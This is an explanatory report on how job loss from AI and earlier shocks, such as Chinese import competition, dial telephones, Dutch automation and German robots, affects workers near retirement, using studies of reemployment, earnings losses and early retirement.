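# How AI-driven job disruption affects older workers near retirement

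## Losing a job in the last decade of working life

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the work in many occupations, and employers may respond by redesigning jobs, cutting them or hiring fewer people. The effect on people close to retirement depends on both how often they lose their jobs and how much the loss harms those who do. Economists commonly define older workers as people aged 55 and over, though the cut-off varies by study. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, became widely available only in late 2022, so most of what economists know about late-career job loss comes from people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

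In the standard American definition, a displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the workplace closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished the position. People who quit or retire on schedule don't count.

Suppose a 35-year-old and a 58-year-old who do the same work at the same firm lose their jobs on the same day. If both had planned to retire at 67, the age at which US Social Security (the public pension) pays full benefits to people born in 1960 or later, the younger worker has about three decades of work left and the older has nine years.

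In January 2024, the median American worker aged 55 or over had been with the same employer for almost 10 years, compared with 2.7 years for workers aged 25 to 34, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*. Long-serving workers learn their firm's products, customers and habits, and often end up near the top of its pay scale. Another firm has little reason to pay for knowledge it can't use, so a laid-off worker's old salary may be well above any new offer. Economists call the lowest wage a job seeker will accept the reservation wage. Someone who bases it on their old salary may turn down several offers before lowering it.

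A 58-year-old who loses a job may have savings or a company pension to live on, and can claim reduced Social Security retirement benefits from age 62. That money cushions the loss, but it also makes it realistic to stop looking for work, whereas a 35-year-old more or less has to keep looking.

### Four routes out

A displaced older worker can find a new job, be unemployed and searching for work, go onto disability benefits, or retire. Economists call it early exit when someone leaves the labor force before the age they had planned, or before the age at which they qualify for a full pension.

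In practice the routes overlap, and how a person is classified depends partly on the benefit rules. In Norway, according to *The Effect of Labor Market Shocks across the Life Cycle* (Salvanes, Willage and Willén, 2022), about 20 percent of people aged 55 to 67 receive a disability pension, most of them after a year of sick leave. Local job prospects influence how doctors assess the applications. A Norwegian who loses a job after the age of 60 and a half can in effect draw unemployment benefits until 67, the mandatory retirement age. A 61-year-old may therefore count as unemployed, disabled or retired while living much the same life, so a comparison that looks at only one of these categories can miss most of what happened after the job loss.

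### The arithmetic of a short horizon

Retraining is the usual advice to people whose skills have lost value. Suppose a course costs $40,000, counting both fees and the wages the student gives up, and raises pay by $5,000 a year afterwards. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so economists discount it, here at 3 percent a year. Over *n* years of work the raise is worth:

Present value = $5,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03

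The raise from a course that costs $40,000 is worth about $98,000 over 30 years, which leaves the student $58,000 ahead. Over five years, the same raise is worth $22,900, and the student loses $17,100. The student breaks even after a little over nine years. A 58-year-old who plans to retire at 67 would get back about $38,900, assuming the course leads to a better job.

This calculation makes long, expensive courses harder to justify, but cheaper ones can still pay off. A $10,000 course with the same $5,000 raise pays for itself in just over two years, so someone aged 60 could still benefit before retiring. The time left until retirement also matters to employers, since a firm that pays to train a new hire wants several years of work in return. Salvanes and colleagues mention drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as the effort of learning in an unfamiliar setting and the lack of classmates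 of the same age.

Salvanes and colleagues used Norwegian administrative records from 1986 to 2018 to follow people who lost jobs between the ages of 20 and 60, either because their workplace closed or because it cut at least 30 percent of its staff within a year. People at the start of their careers went back to school or moved to another local labor market, while those near the end left the workforce for good, many of them going onto a disability pension.

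Having few working years left also limits total lost earnings. A permanent pay cut of $15,000 a year costs $294,000 over 30 years, at the same discount rate, and $68,700 over five. An older worker can therefore lose much more in each remaining year and still lose less in total than someone in mid-career. In Norway, workers in their fifties suffered far larger and more persistent losses in the first years than workers in their twenties, who had almost fully recovered within four years. Yet Salvanes and colleagues found only very modest effects 15 years after job loss for people who had lost jobs in their late fifties. Most of them would have retired by then anyway, so they had few earnings left to lose. The losses still present at 15 years fell on those who had been between their early twenties and late fifties.

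Savings are harder to rebuild late in a career. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Do Older Workers Face Greater Risk of Displacement?*, working into the mid-60s brings in income, avoids the reduction in Social Security for early claiming, lets a 401(k) (an employer-sponsored retirement account) keep growing, and shortens the retirement that the money has to cover. Losing a job can take away all of these benefits at once. If savings earn 3 percent a year, someone who withdraws $50,000 while unemployed has to put back about $2,550 a year to make up for it over 30 years, but about $10,900 a year to do so over five, quite possibly out of a lower wage.

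### The American baseline

The United States surveys displaced workers every two years, in January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers job losses from January 2023 through December 2025 and focuses on the 3.3 million people who had held the lost job for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again (the reemployment rate), 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. The reemployment rate falls steeply with age. The 2024 edition, which covers losses from 2021 through 2023, shows the same decline with age.

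| Age | Reemployed, January 2024 | Reemployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| 55–64 | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 34.4% | 38.6% |

These rates show who had work in January 2026. Respondents may have lost their jobs anywhere from a month to three years before the interview, and some of those without work then may well have found it by the summer. The rates also don't measure pay. Among people of all ages who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

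The share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who had left the labor force fell by 17.0 percentage points, from 36.6 percent in January 2024 to 19.6 percent in January 2026. This drop may overstate the real change. The 2024 figure represented an estimated 390,000 men but came from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, so it probably rests on a few hundred interviews at most. It was also nearly twice the 18.8 percent for women of the same age in that survey. The reemployment rate for everyone aged 55 to 64 hardly changed, which suggests that some of the men who would once have given up were still looking for work and had not found it.

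The survey covers every cause of displacement, but the list of questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published with the 2024 results included none about AI. People could say that their workplace had closed or moved, that there was insufficient work, or that their employer had abolished their position or shift. Call center workers replaced by a chatbot would be counted under abolished positions, along with people whose jobs were cut because of mergers or smaller budgets. That category grew from 37.5 percent of long-tenured displaced workers in the 2024 survey to 44.4 percent in the Bureau's 2026 figures. AI could be part of the reason, but the survey data can't be used to separate its effect from other causes.

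### How long employment stays depressed

To follow people over time, economists in the United States often use the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same people, most of them over 50, every two years. Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Patterns of Older Workers*, used it to trace people who had lost jobs at 50 or later. They estimated the monthly probability that a person without work starts a job and the monthly probability that a person with work stops, then used these to calculate how many people would be employed at each point over the following ten years. Four years after a job loss at 55, the employment rate of displaced workers was still 20 percentage points below that of similar people who had kept their jobs.

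In an earlier version of the study, *Job Loss and Retirement Behavior of Older Men*, Chan and Stevens (1999) estimated that men displaced in their fifties had a three in four chance of returning to work within two years. For men who lost a job at 62, the chance was less than one in three. Many of the new jobs did not last, and much of this extra turnover seems to have come from further layoffs. Two years after losing a job at 55, only 61 percent of displaced men were working, compared with 91 percent of those who had not lost a job. This gap took at least seven years to shrink to 10 percentage points, and it shrank partly because the men who had never lost a job were retiring by then. Several years after the loss, quite a few of the displaced men still described themselves as unemployed rather than retired.

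These men lost their jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, so the exact percentages may not apply in the 2020s. But the age pattern in the latest federal survey suggests that the basic problem persists.

Many older workers stay out of work after losing a job, perhaps because they compare the lower wages on offer with their pensions and sensibly decide to retire, or perhaps because they want to work but can't find anyone to hire them. The difference matters for policy because retraining and job-search help do little for someone who has made a considered decision to retire. Chan and Stevens (2002) tried to separate the two explanations in *How Does Job Loss Affect the Timing of Retirement?*

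Of the people who found new work after losing a job, half took a wage at least 19 percent below their old one, and almost a quarter had their wage halved. Men's earnings dropped by 33 percent at first and were still 19 percent below the expected level after six or more years. Most people kept their pensions. Only 5.5 percent of those with a traditional pension (one that pays a set benefit) and 2.5 percent of those with an individual retirement account through their employer reported losing it. But the amount men's pensions would grow if they delayed retirement fell by more than $10,000. The evidence on savings outside pensions is mixed. The 2002 paper found no statistically significant effect, while the 1999 paper reported substantial reductions.

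Next they calculated each person's "option value" of continued work, the lifetime well-being they could expect from retiring at the best future date minus what they could expect from retiring now. Lower wages and slower pension growth both reduce it. If displaced people retire because they have less to gain from working, then two people with the same option value should be about equally likely to retire, even if only one of them has lost a job.

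A past job loss raised the yearly probability of retirement by about 3 percentage points, from a base of 9 percent for men. About 2.5 of those 3 points remained after Chan and Stevens took the option value into account. Allowing for the possibility that a displaced worker never finds a new job reduced the effect slightly further for men and made no difference for women. People's taste for retirement, measured by the plans they had reported before losing their jobs, didn't explain the result either. Chan and Stevens suggest that difficulty in finding work, the cost of searching and other barriers account for much of the early retirement. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, since they did not measure the barriers themselves, but it fits with the men who continued to call themselves unemployed.

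Losses also vary widely around these averages. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Job loss is not always a disaster—but for some, it is*, studied workers whose firms had closed and found that a small share with catastrophic losses raises the average loss. Older workers lose more than younger ones on average, but a typical 58-year-old may lose considerably less than the average, and an unlucky one far more. Leenders and Wallenius (2025), in *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss*, likewise found that earnings losses in Germany generally grow with age. Employment losses also grow with age until workers near the age at which they can retire.

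### Fewer losses, slower returns

Older workers do have the advantage of losing their jobs less often. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (Pizzinelli and Tavares, 2025) compares US men aged 55 to 69 with men aged 35 to 54 and 21 to 34, using monthly data from 2010 to 2019, after the Great Recession but before the pandemic and generative AI. The older men had a lower separation rate than the younger ones, especially among those without a college education. This rate is the share of employed people who are unemployed a month later, whether they were laid off, quit or reached the end of a contract.

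Older workers may leave their jobs less often partly because people who expect trouble finding another job hesitate to quit. Most of the rest of the difference is probably due to length of service. According to *Age Differences in Job Loss, Job Search, and Reemployment*, older workers are less likely to lose their jobs only because they have generally spent more time with their employers. Seniority helps when a manager is choosing whom to let go, but it is likely to help much less when the employer closes the whole department.

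Unemployed older men took longer to find work than younger men. Among college-educated men, 27 percent of the young unemployed found a job in any given month, compared with 18 percent of the older unemployed. Pizzinelli and Tavares divide one by these monthly rates to get an average search of 3.7 months for young men and 5.6 months for older men, assuming that the chance of finding a job stays the same from month to month. The rates leave out people who have stopped looking, so they probably understate the gap. They also don't show why the gap exists. Older job seekers may be choosier, they may have skills that fewer firms need, or employers may prefer younger applicants. Researchers test for that preference by counting callbacks to fictitious résumés.

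Older men also changed employer, industry and occupation less often than either younger group, and the results for women are similar. In ordinary times this can mean that people have found work that suits them. When a technology shrinks some occupations and expands others, workers who rarely switch have less practice at switching and stand to lose more from it. Pizzinelli and Tavares conclude that older workers are less likely to lose their jobs but may be more vulnerable if they do.

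### Measuring AI's reach

Whether AI causes such losses depends first on which jobs it can affect. An occupation's AI exposure score estimates how much of its work AI could do or speed up. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) measures exposure as the share of a job's tasks that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and other machine learning tools can do efficiently. Web designers and data scientists have many such tasks. Their score would be the same whether AI replaced them or helped them get more done in a day, so a high score is not evidence that anyone has lost a job.

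Some researchers add a second score to exposure, called complementarity, for how likely AI is to assist the person in the job instead of replacing them. Pizzinelli and Tavares use a score based on features such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for errors, the seriousness of a mistake, unstructured decisions and years of training. Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have very similar exposure because all three read and write complicated documents. Complementarity is higher for lawyers and judges than for legal assistants, because few clients or courts would accept an unsupervised machine as a lawyer or judge.

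By this measure, older workers look fairly well placed. Men aged 55 and over were more likely than younger men with the same level of education to hold jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity. However, the complementarity score is essentially a judgment about what the public will tolerate, and its designers defend it mainly for the short term. It also assumes that workers learn to use the tools.

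Neither score measures how well a person could cope with losing a job. That depends on savings, age, the density of the local job market and how easily skills transfer, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) combines such factors into an index for 356 occupations. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million combined high exposure with low capacity. The index scores occupations, so a 61-year-old with no savings gets the same score as the well-paid 35-year-olds who make up most of the occupation.

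To find out how a technology or a benefit rule affected older workers, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. This is harder near retirement than at other ages because so many people stop working anyway. Much of the research uses one of two designs.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group affected by a shock with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. It uses the unaffected group to estimate what would have happened without the shock, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Salvanes and colleagues compared displaced Norwegian workers with workers who had kept their jobs. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a comparison group limited to workers whose own firms later closed or made mass layoffs.

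A regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the age at which a benefit begins. People born a few weeks apart are otherwise much alike, so a jump in retirement at the cut-off is probably due to the benefit, as long as no other rule changes at the same age.

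## Chinese import competition and older factory workers

The share of US spending on goods that went to Chinese products rose from 0.6 percent in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, growing fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell by a third, from 12.6 percent to 8.4 percent. Economists have followed the affected workers and places for almost two decades, making this one of the best-studied recent cases of demand for people's work falling through no fault of their own.

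The competition varied widely across industries. By 2007, China supplied more than 40 percent of US imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic shoes, but Chinese firms had hardly entered the US markets for food, chemicals or transportation equipment. A town that made furniture could therefore lose much of its factory work while a town of the same size that canned vegetables was little affected.

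### Measuring exposure to imports

Factories close for many reasons, so researchers can't blame China wherever factory jobs disappeared. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, worked out how much competition each area should have faced, given what it already made. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They then assigned each zone a part of the growth in Chinese imports:

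Exposure per worker = Σ (zone's share of US jobs in an industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ all workers in the zone

The sum includes all manufacturing industries. Suppose a zone has 100,000 workers and a tenth of the country's furniture jobs. If furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion, the zone's share is $100 million, or $1,000 per worker.

Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of a product, and that demand helps American factories too. To isolate the growth caused by changes in China, the three economists predicted US imports from China using the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If imports of Chinese shoes rose in all of these countries at once, the likely cause was that Chinese shoes had become cheaper. This method would mislead if demand had shifted similarly in all these countries,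 but a second measure that removes the effect of demand in the importing countries gave similar results. The economists couldn't entirely rule out that automation had weakened the same industries in every rich country and so allowed imports to grow.

### What happened in exposed places

Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults with a job by 0.77 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, imports per worker in the median commuting zone grew at a rate of $2,110 per decade. Each additional $1,000 also lowered average weekly pay by about 0.8 percent, and the decline was in jobs outside manufacturing. Former factory workers were looking for those jobs while local customers had less to spend.

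The employment rate fell by about as much among people aged 50 to 64 as among those aged 35 to 49 and 16 to 34, but the oldest group was less likely to keep looking for work. People leaving the labor force accounted for 84 percent of the fall in employment in the oldest group, compared with 71 percent in the middle group and 68 percent in the youngest. The oldest group's losses were also more concentrated outside manufacturing. For example, a 58-year-old could lose a job in a shop or a trucking firm because a nearby furniture plant had closed.

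Government payments rose by about $58 a year per resident for each $1,000 of imports per worker. Social Security retirement benefits accounted for $10 of this and disability insurance for about $8. Payments under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose jobs to imports, rose by 23 cents.

The disability result is firmer than the retirement result. The number of people on disability insurance rose by about one for every ten jobs lost, and most people who start receiving it stay on it until they retire or die. Autor and colleagues thought it likely that older workers and people without a college education made up most of the increase, but they had no local figures by age to check this. The estimate for retirement benefits is less precise, and benefits per resident also rise when a place has more pensioners, so the extra $10 doesn't prove that people claimed early.

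Together, these payments were far smaller than the lost income. Wages and salaries fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult for the same $1,000 of exposure.

### What happened to the workers themselves

Area figures can't show what happened to individual workers. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014) used Social Security records to follow 508,129 people from 1992 to 2007, all of whom had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991. They measured each person's exposure by the later growth of Chinese imports in the person's 1991 industry, relative to the size of the US market for that industry's products. Most of their results compare a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

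Over the 16 years, the more exposed worker's total earnings were lower by an amount equal to 46 percent of one year's earlier pay. Most of this loss came from lower earnings in years when the person worked, and little came from whole years without earnings. The records can't separate the effects of lower wages, shorter hours and months without a job. As a check, the economists looked at people who had worked in the same industries from 1976 to 1991, before the import surge, and found no comparable loss.

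Moving to another employer made up for only part of the lost pay. The more exposed worker lost 61 percent of a year's pay at the original employer and another 20 percent at other firms in the same industry, then made up about 40 percent of a year's pay at factories in other industries. Jobs outside manufacturing added almost nothing on balance. Many who moved went to industries that Chinese competitors were also entering, so they faced import competition again a few years later.

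The losses varied much more by length of service and pay than by age. The table uses the same gap in exposure for each group.

| Group at the start | Earnings lost over 16 years, as a share of one year's earlier pay |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years with employer | 101% |
| 5 years or more with employer | 12% |
| Aged 22–35 | 58% |
| Aged 36–49 | 38% |
| Lowest-paid third for their age | 122% |
| Highest-paid third for their age | 1% |

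The gap between the two age groups is not statistically significant, but there is some sign that the losses took different forms. Younger workers' pay in the years they worked was about 4 percent lower, compared with less than 2 percent for the older group. The older group lost slightly more time, about five weeks on average over the 16 years. Lost time is recorded only as whole calendar years without earnings, so that average probably reflects a small number of people who stopped working altogether.

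*Trade Adjustment* covers everyone who started out in an exposed industry, including those who kept their jobs throughout. Workers with under five years' service lost more than twice as much time at their original employer as longer-serving workers did, and seniority seems to have protected many people from being laid off. This is compatible with the usual finding that long-serving workers lose most when they lose a job, because that finding comes from studies that look only at people whose jobs have gone. The result for length of service provides little evidence about how long-serving workers fared if they were laid off.

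The study has a serious gap for people near retirement, because nobody in it was older than 49 in 1992. About three-quarters of the import growth came after 1999, when the older group was between 43 and 56, so some of them faced the heaviest competition in their fifties. But the oldest people in the study didn't turn 62 until 2005, so it can't show whether import competition led people to claim their retirement pensions early.

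The more exposed worker was 0.6 percentage points more likely to receive disability insurance at some point, and the benefits replaced about 5 percent of the lost earnings. The increase in likelihood was more than twice as large when the sample also included people with low or interrupted earnings.

### Newcomers took the new jobs

China's share of the US market for manufactured goods leveled off after 2007, but areas exposed to Chinese imports kept losing factory jobs through 2019. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked employer and census records in 43 states to compare areas of average exposure with areas one standard deviation above it. By 2019, the more exposed areas had lost about one in seven of their factory jobs but gained more than twice as many jobs in other industries, nearly all of them after 2010. The new jobs tended to be in lower-paying industries,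 and many were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants.

Former factory workers who left manufacturing accounted for less than 6 percent of the job growth. Almost all of it came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. The working-age population grew faster than the number of jobs, so the employment rate in 2019 was still about a percentage point lower than in less exposed areas. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

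Most of the net job growth in exposed areas was among people aged 40 to 64, but this doesn't show that workers who were already older in 2000 did well. People in that age group in 2019 had been between 21 and 45 in 2000. The growth also partly reflects a larger population of that age, as fewer residents left for jobs elsewhere.

Autor and colleagues also followed people who held factory jobs in 2000. By 2010, their employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower in the more exposed areas, and by 2019 it had mostly caught up. However, the calculation excludes people once they reach 65, so the 2019 result covers only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. For factory workers who were in their fifties in 2000, the recovery came too late to help much. Across all ages, most of the original workers neither left the labor force nor fully made up their lost earnings, and Autor and colleagues describe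 them as aging in place.

### Why the losses lasted

Workers in exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave areas that lost their industries. They may have lacked the money to move or wanted to stay near family. Housing there also became cheaper, and the places they might have moved to were often losing factories too. *Places versus people* doesn't settle which of these reasons mattered most. Workers near retirement also have little time to earn back the cost of a move or a long course.

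Concentrated job losses also hurt other residents. The effects that researchers have found in exposed areas include falling house prices and tax revenues, more poverty, and more deaths related to drugs and alcohol (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). When a plant closed, a 60-year-old homeowner could lose a job and also part of the home value they were counting on for retirement.

### Denmark and Switzerland

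Denmark offers all displaced workers job-search help and subsidized training. *Workers Beneath the Floodgates* follows Danish manufacturing workers from 1999 to 2010, a period when China's entry into the World Trade Organization ended import quotas on some Chinese products. According to VoxEU, most of the service jobs that displaced workers found were full-time, but the workers continued to have difficulties in those jobs, partly because the skills from their old occupations were hard to transfer.

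The Danish results by age are less encouraging. VoxChina's *A Biological Clock Explanation for the Gender Gap in Earnings* reports that by 2007, older men at firms hit hard by Chinese competition earned much less than those at less affected firms. "Older" here means past the usual age for having children, so the group includes many people well short of retirement. The Danish system may have helped people back into full-time work, but it didn't prevent these losses. Because everyone was entitled to the help, there is no comparison group to show how much larger the losses might have been without it.

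*Old Before Their Time* studies a trade liberalization in Switzerland that was unrelated to China, comparing the affected industries with other manufacturing and with services. After the change was announced, older workers in the affected industries became more likely to retire early, while employment of men around 30 rose. Older workers left partly because surviving firms were moving them out to prepare for tougher competition. Firm closures did not account for the pattern.

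In the United States, by contrast, the share of older workers rose more between 2001 and 2007 in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports, according to *Forever young where older workers keep on working*. An industry's workforce gets older when it stops hiring, so this doesn't mean older Americans benefited from the competition. The 2025 study found that factory employment in exposed areas shrank mostly because fewer young people entered it.

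### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lower wages outside manufacturing and the heavy losses among older people in service jobs both depended on many layoffs hitting one place at once. These findings probably carry over least to AI, because AI exposure is highest in office work and almost every city has offices. A legal assistant who loses a job in Chicago still has thousands of other employers within commuting distance, and the local housing market is unlikely to collapse. The likely exceptions are towns that rely on a single call center or insurance office.

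Workers tended to move from one threatened job to another more because of their skills than because of their location. AI could make this problem worse, since a bookkeeper's experience is worth most in another office, which may be buying the same software. The highest-paid factory workers suffered almost no loss, largely because they left manufacturing, but an office worker's obvious alternatives are often other office jobs. The experience of those factory workers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to well-paid professionals in their late fifties.

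Office work is widespread, which also makes AI's effects harder to measure. *The China Syndrome* compares areas, a method that shows how much worse the more exposed ones did but misses any loss they all shared. If AI eliminated the same share of jobs in every city, this method would show no effect.

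## Telephone operators and workers at automating firms

Automation sometimes arrives on a known date, unlike Chinese imports, which built up over years and affected whole industries. If the date differs between cities or firms, researchers can compare people whose jobs have just changed with similar people whose jobs haven't changed yet. Economists have done this for American telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s and for employees of Dutch firms since 2000.

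### From switchboards to dial telephones

In 1920, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who plugged wires into a switchboard to connect the two lines. About 2 percent of working women had this job, and more than two-thirds of the telephone industry's operators were 25 or younger. Telephone companies needed more operators as their networks grew, since the thousandth subscriber in a town adds 999 possible connections. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, turned to rotary dials that sent electrical pulses to a mechanical switch. Its engineers expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities. Those who remained would handle long-distance calls, information requests and emergencies.

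An exchange could switch to dial telephones in a few minutes, and a city of under 100,000 people usually converted all at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and local newspapers to date the change in 261 such cities, and compared them with more than 2,500 that had not converted by 1940. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its switchboards until March 1939.

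This comparison assumes that AT&T did not automate first where jobs for women were already growing or disappearing. The timing depended mostly on population, because mechanical switching was worth its cost only in larger markets, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in a companion study. After adjusting for city size, they found that young women's employment had followed similar paths in cities that were about to convert and cities that were not.

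Following the operators themselves was harder, since most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to find about 27,500 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared each one with working women from her neighborhood who were of similar age and family situation:

Effect = (operators − neighbors in converted cities) − (operators − neighbors in unconverted cities)

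Comparing operators with their neighbors accounts for other changes in the city, while the comparison with unconverted cities removes patterns common to operators everywhere, such as leaving the job young.

### The operators ten years later

The table gives the effect of the changeover on women who were operators at the start of the decade, in percentage points.

| Age at the start | Still a telephone operator | Working at all |
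|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |

The employment effects for the two younger groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect on the oldest group is clearer, and it is large given that only 57 percent of the women in that group, counting both operators and neighbors, were working ten years later.

Older operators lost more of these jobs mainly because more of them had made a career of the work, while most teenagers would have left anyway. In unconverted cities, operators aged 26 and over were about 40 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be operators ten years later, compared with 17 points for teenagers. Dividing the losses by these figures shows that the changeover ended roughly 30 percent of continuing careers in both groups.

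Women who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. This effect was no larger for older operators, who seem to have lost more from not working than from taking worse jobs. But the census did not record pay until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of each occupation, which misses any pay cut within an occupation.

Few operators found other work in the telephone industry, where the new jobs maintaining the switches went mostly to men. In 1933 the federal Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 were working elsewhere, many for lower wages after a period of unemployment.

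"Older" in this study means 26 or over. The group includes women up to 60, but Feigenbaum and Gross don't report separate results for those in their fifties. A 30-year-old operator had decades of possible work ahead of her, and in the 1920s many women stopped working when they married. An operator in her sixties also couldn't rely on Social Security, which paid no monthly pensions until 1940. The study is good evidence that people who have invested most in an occupation lose most when it disappears, but it doesn't show how much a 58-year-old would lose.

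### Why younger women found other work

The changeover cut the number of young operators by 50 to 80 percent, yet young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came of age before it. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5 points. Women in their early twenties moved into offices and restaurants about equally, but teenagers went mostly into restaurants, which paid less.

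Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for instance. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. They found no sign that wages fell, though they can't rule out a change of up to 10 percent in either direction. However, employment did fall after the changeover in cities that the Great Depression had hit hardest.

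Later groups of women aged 26 to 35 had no drop in employment either. Being over 25 was therefore probably not the main handicap for the displaced operators, who, unlike women of the same age a decade later, had spent years learning a job that no longer existed. This evidence is fairly weak, because so few women in their late twenties and thirties were operators that even a real effect would be hard to see.

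### Spending spikes at Dutch firms

Statistics Netherlands asks firms how much they pay outside suppliers for automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) links the 2000–2016 answers of 35,567 firms to records of their employees' jobs, pay and benefits.

Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the economists looked for years in which spending jumped:

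Automation spending in one year ÷ average total costs ≥ 3 × (average automation spending in other years ÷ average total costs)

A firm that usually spends 1 percent of its costs on automation would have to spend at least 3 percent to count as having a spike. About 29 percent of the firms had a spike, and most of those had only one.

Firms that never had a spike make a poor comparison group because automating firms added jobs about 2 percent a year faster over the whole period. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that job growth at automating firms slowed markedly around the spike. The economists instead compared employees of firms that had just automated with employees of firms that would do so at least five years later. Everyone in the main comparison had worked for their employer for at least three years, and the two groups had similar earnings and worked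 in the same industries.

The design depends on the timing of the spike being close to random. A statistical model that used each firm's size, wages and workforce predicted the year of the spike only about 4 to 5 percent better than guessing. But a new manager might both buy machines and push people out. When Bessen and colleagues dropped firms that had recently hired a highly paid employee, the losses were somewhat smaller, so management changes may explain a little of the effect.

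### Lost days and lower pay

Employees of automating firms became more likely to leave, and the difference grew over time. In the fourth year after the spike, 12.5 percent of those still at the firm left, versus 8.8 percent in the comparison group. The records don't show who resigned and who was laid off. *Automatic Reaction*, an early draft, concluded that automation displaces far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

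Annual earnings were 1 percent lower in the year of the spike, and the gap widened to 3 percent by the fourth year after it. The total loss over the five years was about 10 percent of one year's pay, or €4,000. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), reports a loss of 9 percent. These averages include the many employees who stayed and may have lost nothing, so some of those who left must have lost far more.

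Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work. Employees of automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job over the five years, and the daily wages of those in work showed no clear change. That would distinguish automation from mass layoffs, after which people often return to work at lower pay. However, 13 days is less than 4 percent of a year, well below a 10 percent loss. Cuts in daily pay too small to detect clearly in the data and moves into self-employment may account for some of the rest.

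Extra benefits, nearly all for unemployment, replaced only about 15 percent of the lost earnings, even though eligible Dutch workers could draw unemployment benefits for up to 38 months.

### Dutch workers over 50

Employees aged 50 and over lost an average of 3.1 percent of a year's pay in each of the five years, or about 15 percent in total. Employees in their forties lost about 7 percent in total. The gap between the two groups is only marginally significant, and the estimates for employees under 40 are too imprecise to distinguish from those for employees aged 50 and over. The published version also reports larger losses for older workers.

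At automating firms, workers over 50 lost more than their younger colleagues because they spent longer without work after leaving, not because they left at higher rates. American men near retirement also take longer than younger men to find a new job, but the Dutch result links the longer time without work to automation specifically.

By the fourth year after the spike, employees of automating firms were 0.3 percentage points more likely to be drawing retirement benefits before the legal retirement age than the comparison group, whose rate was 1.7 percent. This increase of about 18 percent came entirely from the oldest employees. Because the average employee in the study was about 41, the increase among people old enough to retire early must have been considerably larger than 0.3 points.

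People who had joined the firm less than three years before the spike had no measurable loss. They may have adapted more easily because they knew less about the old way of working. Firms may also have hired some of them with the new system in mind, in which case we can learn little from them about how automation affects people who were already there.

The data don't include occupations, so a warehouse worker whose job a machine took over counts the same as an accountant at the same firm. The averages therefore probably understate the effects on workers whose own tasks the firm automated.

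### German robots and the people already employed

Industrial robots in Germany affected existing employees very differently. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, much as *The China Syndrome* did for imports. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many service jobs. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs.

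Young people entering the labor market bore most of the burden. Where robots were spreading, workers who already had factory jobs were more likely to stay with their employer, because many took over new tasks in the same plant. The 2018 version, *Adjusting to Robots*, likewise found that these workers' risk of displacement did not increase and that many changed occupation without changing employer.

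Part of the contrast with the Netherlands may come from how the economists measured automation. Robot use in an industry is an average across plants that bought many robots and those that bought none, while the Dutch study looks at the firms that spent money on automation. The difference between factories and services is a less likely explanation, since Dutch manufacturing employees lost about as much as other Dutch employees.

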